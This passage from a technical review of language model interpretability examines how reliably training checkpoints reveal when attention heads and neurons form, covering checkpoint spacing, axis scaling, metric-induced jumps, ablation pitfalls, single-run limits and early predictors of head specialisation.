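Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, also report considerable stability. They trained five small GPT-2 models separately and looked for neurons that responded similarly across them. Most of these neurons persisted between steps 100,000 and 300,000, especially in the deeper layers. Neurons that develop in several separate runs may be unusually stable, so we cannot infer from them how much a typical neuron changes.

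The evidence that individual neurons change roles is weaker. Most of Pythia 70M's early German neurons stopped detecting German, and neurons in OpenCoder left the carrier sets for particular Python elements, but neither result shows that the neurons took on a new function. OpenCoder's data cover 169 elements, so researchers could use them to check whether a neuron that leaves one set joins another more often than similar neurons do. They would then need to ablate the neuron before and after the change, since a neuron in superposition may already have been contributing to both elements.

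## How reliable checkpoint measurements are, and whether they predict a head's later role

Wilam's repeat measurements of OpenCoder at the same checkpoint reveal errors from the choice of prompts. Errors from checkpoint spacing, the choice of score or reliance on a single training run can still make a change look earlier, later or more sudden than it was.

### Gaps between checkpoints

A change between two checkpoints looks like a single jump, even if it was gradual. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tested six checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B on 30 prompts in which every label appeared only once, so there was no repeated label to copy. The model answered with a label on 18 to 22 prompts at the first three checkpoints and on one to five at the last three. The drop happened between 315 and 839 billion tokens, a gap longer than Pythia's entire training run, and the six results would be the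 same whether it was sudden or steady.

Wide gaps between checkpoints can also make two changes look simultaneous. In Xu's main set of Pythia 1B checkpoints, induction heads and attention sinks both first appear at 6.3 billion tokens. But Xu also measured induction scores at step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens, to check the screening threshold of 50, and one head already scored 125. The first induction head therefore formed by a third of the token count that the main checkpoints suggest, or earlier. Xu doesn't report the number of sinks at that step, so it is still unknown which formed first.

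One way to limit the problem is to save checkpoints more often early in training, when most things change. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) let the gap grow steadily from 100 steps at the start of a run to 25,000 at step one million. The $n$th checkpoint then falls at step

$$t_n \approx 4{,}016\left(e^{0.0249\,n}-1\right)$$

which gives 222 checkpoints, including the one at step zero. The gap is about 350 steps at step 10,000 and 12,550 at step 500,000. A change lasting 1,000 steps would span about three checkpoints at the earlier point, but would probably fall between two at the later one. The same change would look gradual early in training and instantaneous later.

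Carroll and colleagues avoided this by combining two schedules. In runs of 150,000 steps, they saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and about 700 more at logarithmic intervals, for a total of about 2,200. Their transformers had fewer than three million parameters, and saving that many checkpoints of a large model would take far more storage.

A single unusual checkpoint can cause a formula to date a change wrongly. In OLMo-2 7B, the number of retrieval heads briefly fell to 112 after rising from about 100 to as many as 449. Bayram notes that a method based on the largest difference between checkpoints would have placed the onset at the recovery from this dip. The formula that Chen and colleagues used for BERT, which finds the point where the slope increases most, would have a similar problem. If the counts around the dip were 350, 112 and 350, the slope would increase by 476 there, compared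 with at most 349 at the real rise. Bayram instead dated the onset to when the count crossed the midpoint between its early and late levels, and the dip did not affect this date.

### How a logarithmic axis changes the shape

Researchers often plot training time on a logarithmic axis, where each doubling takes up the same width. This stretches the early part of training and compresses the rest. Xu describes the spread of attention sinks as a sharp phase transition in OLMo and a gradual rise in Pythia and OLMoE. Xu's own figures show how much this depends on the axis:

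| Model | Interval (billion tokens) | Share of heads that are sinks | Points gained per doubling | Points gained per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 6.3 to 21 | 11% to 30% | 11 | 1.3 |
| OLMoE | 20 to 104 | 4% to 42% | 16 | 0.46 |
| OLMo 1B | 117 to 264 | 7% to 70% | 54 | 0.43 |

OLMo's rise is by far the steepest of the three per doubling but the slowest per billion tokens. These rates are averages over each interval, so OLMo may have changed much faster during part of its interval. But the measurements alone do not establish that its transition was sharp and the others gradual.

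A logarithmic axis is useful for showing early and late changes in one plot, but a claim that something happened quickly should also hold on a linear axis of steps or tokens, as it does for the breaks in BERT.

### Scores that turn gradual gains into jumps

A jump may also come from the score. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made this argument about emergent abilities, which are abilities that small models seem to lack and larger ones have. Suppose a task has an answer of $L$ tokens and the model gets each token right with probability $p$. If the tokens are independent, which is only roughly true, then

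$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^L, \qquad \text{expected wrong tokens} \approx L(1-p)$$

For a five-digit answer with one token per digit, this gives:

| Probability of each correct digit | Whole answer correct | Expected wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.98 | 90% | 0.1 |

The number of wrong digits falls in proportion to the improvement in $p$. Accuracy stays low for a long time and then climbs steeply, even though the model has not changed suddenly.

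Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on two arithmetic tasks. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits seemed to jump as the models got larger, but the number of wrong digits in the same answers fell smoothly. A larger test set showed that the small models were better than chance. A model that answers one question in 1,000 correctly will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the emergent abilities identified by earlier researchers appeared under two scoring methods. One requires the whole answer to match exactly, and the other gives credit only if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability.

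Their evidence compares models of different sizes, but the same arithmetic applies to checkpoints of one model and to counts of specialised heads. Xu counts a head as a sink once its attention to the first token is 30 times the baseline. Between the two OLMo checkpoints, the count rose from 19 to 180 of the 256 heads. The count would have jumped even if each head strengthened gradually, provided that many crossed the threshold at around the same time. Plotting the attention ratios would show whether this happened.

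Not every jump disappears when the score changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested intermediate checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval, two multiple-choice exams. Besides accuracy, it used the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{C}\left(y_{ij}-\hat{y}_{ij}\right)^2$$

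Here $\hat{y}_{ij}$ is the probability the model gives to option $j$ of question $i$, and $y_{ij}$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. All three scores began to improve only after the training loss fell below a certain level.

This shows that a threshold can remain when the score is changed, but the threshold is in loss rather than time. Loss falls slowly late in training, so a sharp turn at a particular loss could still take many billions of tokens. The BERT study is better evidence for sudden changes in time, because its breaks remained when both attention and grammar were measured with continuous scores.

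### Jumps hidden in a smooth average

Conversely, a model can change suddenly while its loss curve stays smooth. Barez and colleagues point out that average loss usually improves gradually, while performance on individual tasks can change sharply. If a model suddenly learns something that lowers the loss by 2 nats on 0.5% of tokens, the average loss falls by only 0.01 nats. If 100 such changes happen at different times, the average falls by 1 nat in total, and the curve may still look smooth.

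Something similar happened when Chen and colleagues suppressed syntactic attention in BERT. The model improved in abrupt steps on shorter and shorter text segments, but its overall loss on unseen text declined smoothly.

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, report a similar contrast in a model with 3.6 million parameters that learned to write Shakespeare one character at a time. Average word length and the number of correctly spelled words changed together early in training, while the loss curve showed no transition. The time axis was linear, so a logarithmic scale did not produce this transition. But a word counts as correct only if every character is right, and scoring this way can create a jump, so the result is weaker evidence than the BERT experiment.

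Hidden jumps also limit what developers can learn by testing a model partway through training. Barez and colleagues warn that such tests give limited assurance about the finished model, because a hazardous ability could appear after a little more training.

### When two patching measures disagree

The choice of score also affects which heads seem important. *Ghost Heads Across Training* (2026) followed OLMo-3-7B through pre-training, mid-training and RL-Zero, a stage of reinforcement learning, and used two measures of the effect of patching heads. The greedy measure uses only the model's most probable answer, while the distributional measure also includes the probabilities of other answers. The two agreed on most components. The exceptions were "ghost heads", which strongly affected the greedy measure but had almost no effect on the distributional one.

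A near-tie could produce this pattern. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.30 and a wrong one 0.31, patching a head puts the right answer first even if it shifts only 0.01 from the wrong answer to the right one. The greedy measure counts this as a complete recovery, although the probabilities have hardly changed.

Ghost heads were most common when the training objective changed, and they faded within each stage. During mid-training, the patching effects became concentrated in a few heads on which both measures agreed. RL-Zero also changes the objective, but it did not bring ghost heads back. The pattern recurred in three model families. Researchers who use only the greedy measure just after a change of objective could easily mistake ghost heads for new specialists.

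The same study shows how the number of attempts affects the date of an ability. On arithmetic and other mathematics problems, the model could find a correct answer within 32 attempts long before it could do so reliably on the first. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^{32}$$

When $p$ is only 0.05, this is 81%. A lenient score can make an ability seem complete early in training, just as an exact-match score can make it seem absent.

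### How other heads can hide a head's importance

Ablation can underestimate a head's importance if other heads already do the same job, or if later components change their output to compensate for the missing signal, an effect called self-repair.

*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (Li, 2026) gives an example that may involve such backups. Pythia encodes position by rotating each query and key through angles that depend on the token's position. Li removed the part of each head's attention score that depends on whether one token comes before or after another. In Pythia 410M, doing this to head (5,2), the strongest previous-token head, raised the loss on repeated sequences from 0.52 to 2.24. Doing it to other strong previous-token heads barely changed the loss.

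Li thinks the other heads may be redundant, but they might instead not supply the induction heads at all. Removing them one at a time can't distinguish these explanations, but removing several together could. If performance then fell much further than expected from the separate effects, the heads were redundant.

Backup heads can create a false impression of turnover during training. If a second head learns the same job between two checkpoints, ablating the first will do less damage at the later one, even though the first head has not changed. Researchers can check for this by measuring the head's direct contribution while holding later components at their normal activations, as Quirke and colleagues did for the German neuron. Xu's three former induction heads in Pythia are a more convincing case of lost roles, because their attention patterns disappeared along with their ablation effects.

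An ablation effect can also change direction. Early in OLMo-2 7B's training, removing duplicate-token heads made the model more likely to answer with a label when no label had been repeated. By the end of training, removing them made it less likely, according to *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*. If the effect changed gradually, it must have passed through zero, and a researcher who tested only a checkpoint from that point would have concluded that the heads did not matter.

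### What one training run cannot show

A public checkpoint series usually comes from a single training run. Repeating the measurements on that run, or using more test prompts, does not show what would have happened with different initial weights or a different order of training text. Even agreement among several runs can be weak evidence. If an event happens in only half of all runs, a set of three runs will all show it one time in eight.

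Comparing different models does not solve the problem. Another study, *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026), found that the same procedure could be used on Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, but the circuits it identified were not consistent between them. Since the models also differ in data and design, we cannot tell how much of this inconsistency is due to chance. The study used ten random seeds per comparison to select control heads for ablation, not to repeat the training.

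When researchers have repeated training runs, the timing of a change has usually varied less than which heads were involved. Li trained two-layer models on a task that requires induction, with five seeds for each design. Induction formed at step 600 in every run with learned position vectors. In the runs with rotated queries and keys, it formed at step 940 on average, with a spread of 55 steps. But the six versions of Xu's 51-million-parameter model had different circuits. This suggests that the timing seen in one run is more reliable than the list of heads, though most of the repeated runs involve small models.

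Averaging several runs can introduce a further error. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that the distribution of performance across random seeds sometimes has two peaks, as it would if some runs had acquired an ability and others had not. If ten runs each jump from 0% to 100% at different times, their average rises gradually, even though no run ever scored in between. Researchers need to plot the individual runs as well as the average.

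### Recognising a future specialist

If a head's future role were visible before it formed, researchers could watch that head closely or intervene on it. Xu looked for an early sign in how varied a head's outputs are. For each head, Xu collected the outputs on 2,000 test sequences and calculated what share of their total squared size, $p_i$, lay along each of their main directions. The spread is

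$$\text{PR} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right)$$

If all the outputs lie along one direction, the spread is 1. If they are divided equally among ten directions, it is 10. These are the values for head (4,4), which became the strongest induction head in Pythia 1B:

| Training tokens (billions) | Spread of outputs | Induction score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.54 | 27.4 | 0.2 |
| 1.07 | 13.2 | 3.9 |
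| 6.29 | 48.1 | 171.8 |
| 300 | 28.3 | 181.6 |

The spread had risen tenfold by 0.54 billion tokens, and the induction score first exceeded 50 at 6.29 billion. Xu describes this as a lead of about 12 times in tokens, but it could be anywhere from 2 to 47 times, because the spread rose between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens and the induction score passed 50 between 1.07 and 6.29 billion. If (4,4) was the head that had already reached a score of 125 at step 1,000, comparing the first measurements above each level would give a lead of about 4 times.

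Xu found that the spread was elevated at or before the threshold crossing for all ten final induction heads examined in the three models. It typically rose one or two checkpoints before the crossing. For sinks it rose two to four checkpoints before, but for previous-token heads it did not rise early.

All these heads were chosen by their final role, so the result shows that future induction heads had varied outputs early on, not that most heads with varied outputs became induction heads. Suppose 40 of Pythia's 128 heads had a high spread at 0.54 billion tokens, including all three final induction heads. A head picked at random from those 40 would be a future induction head only 7.5% of the time. Xu warns that ranking heads by their spread over training puts sinks and general-purpose heads from the first two layers above the induction heads. A high spread seems to show that a head's behaviour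 has started to depend on the text, but not which role the head will take on.

Li tested prediction more directly, using 22 checkpoints each of Pythia 160M and 410M. In the finished models, the strongest previous-token heads have unusually large directional parts in their query and key weights. Before looking at the checkpoints, Li registered the question of whether this property could predict which head would become the previous-token head.

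It could not. For the first 0.5 billion tokens, the weights of all heads looked random on this measure. At step 512, the eventual head's attention to the previous token had reached 0.37, but its directional part was still smaller than that of about 96% of heads in the same model. By step 1,000, its attention had reached 0.95 and its directional part was in the largest tenth. Pythia has no checkpoints between these two steps, so the order of the changes is unknown.

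In the two-layer models, Li also penalised the directional part until it almost disappeared. Induction took about 1.4 times as long to form, but a previous-token head still developed in another way. The property therefore commonly results from learning the role but is not required for it.

Xu's and Li's results are compatible because Xu started with the final induction heads and looked back for an early sign they shared, while Li tested whether an early sign could identify the right head in advance. A sign found in every future specialist is still useless for prediction if many other heads have it too. The measures also differed, since the spread describes a head's outputs and Li's measure describes its query and key weights. Previous-token heads are the only type that both studies examined for early signs, and neither found a signal that appeared before the heads specialised.

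Researchers could test Xu's signal as a predictor by using it to rank every head at a checkpoint before any induction head has formed, then counting how many of the top-ranked heads later become induction heads. They would need to fix the rule in advance and apply it to several new runs. In Pythia 1B, three of the 128 heads passed the induction screen at the end of training, so picking a head at random would be right about 2% of the time.
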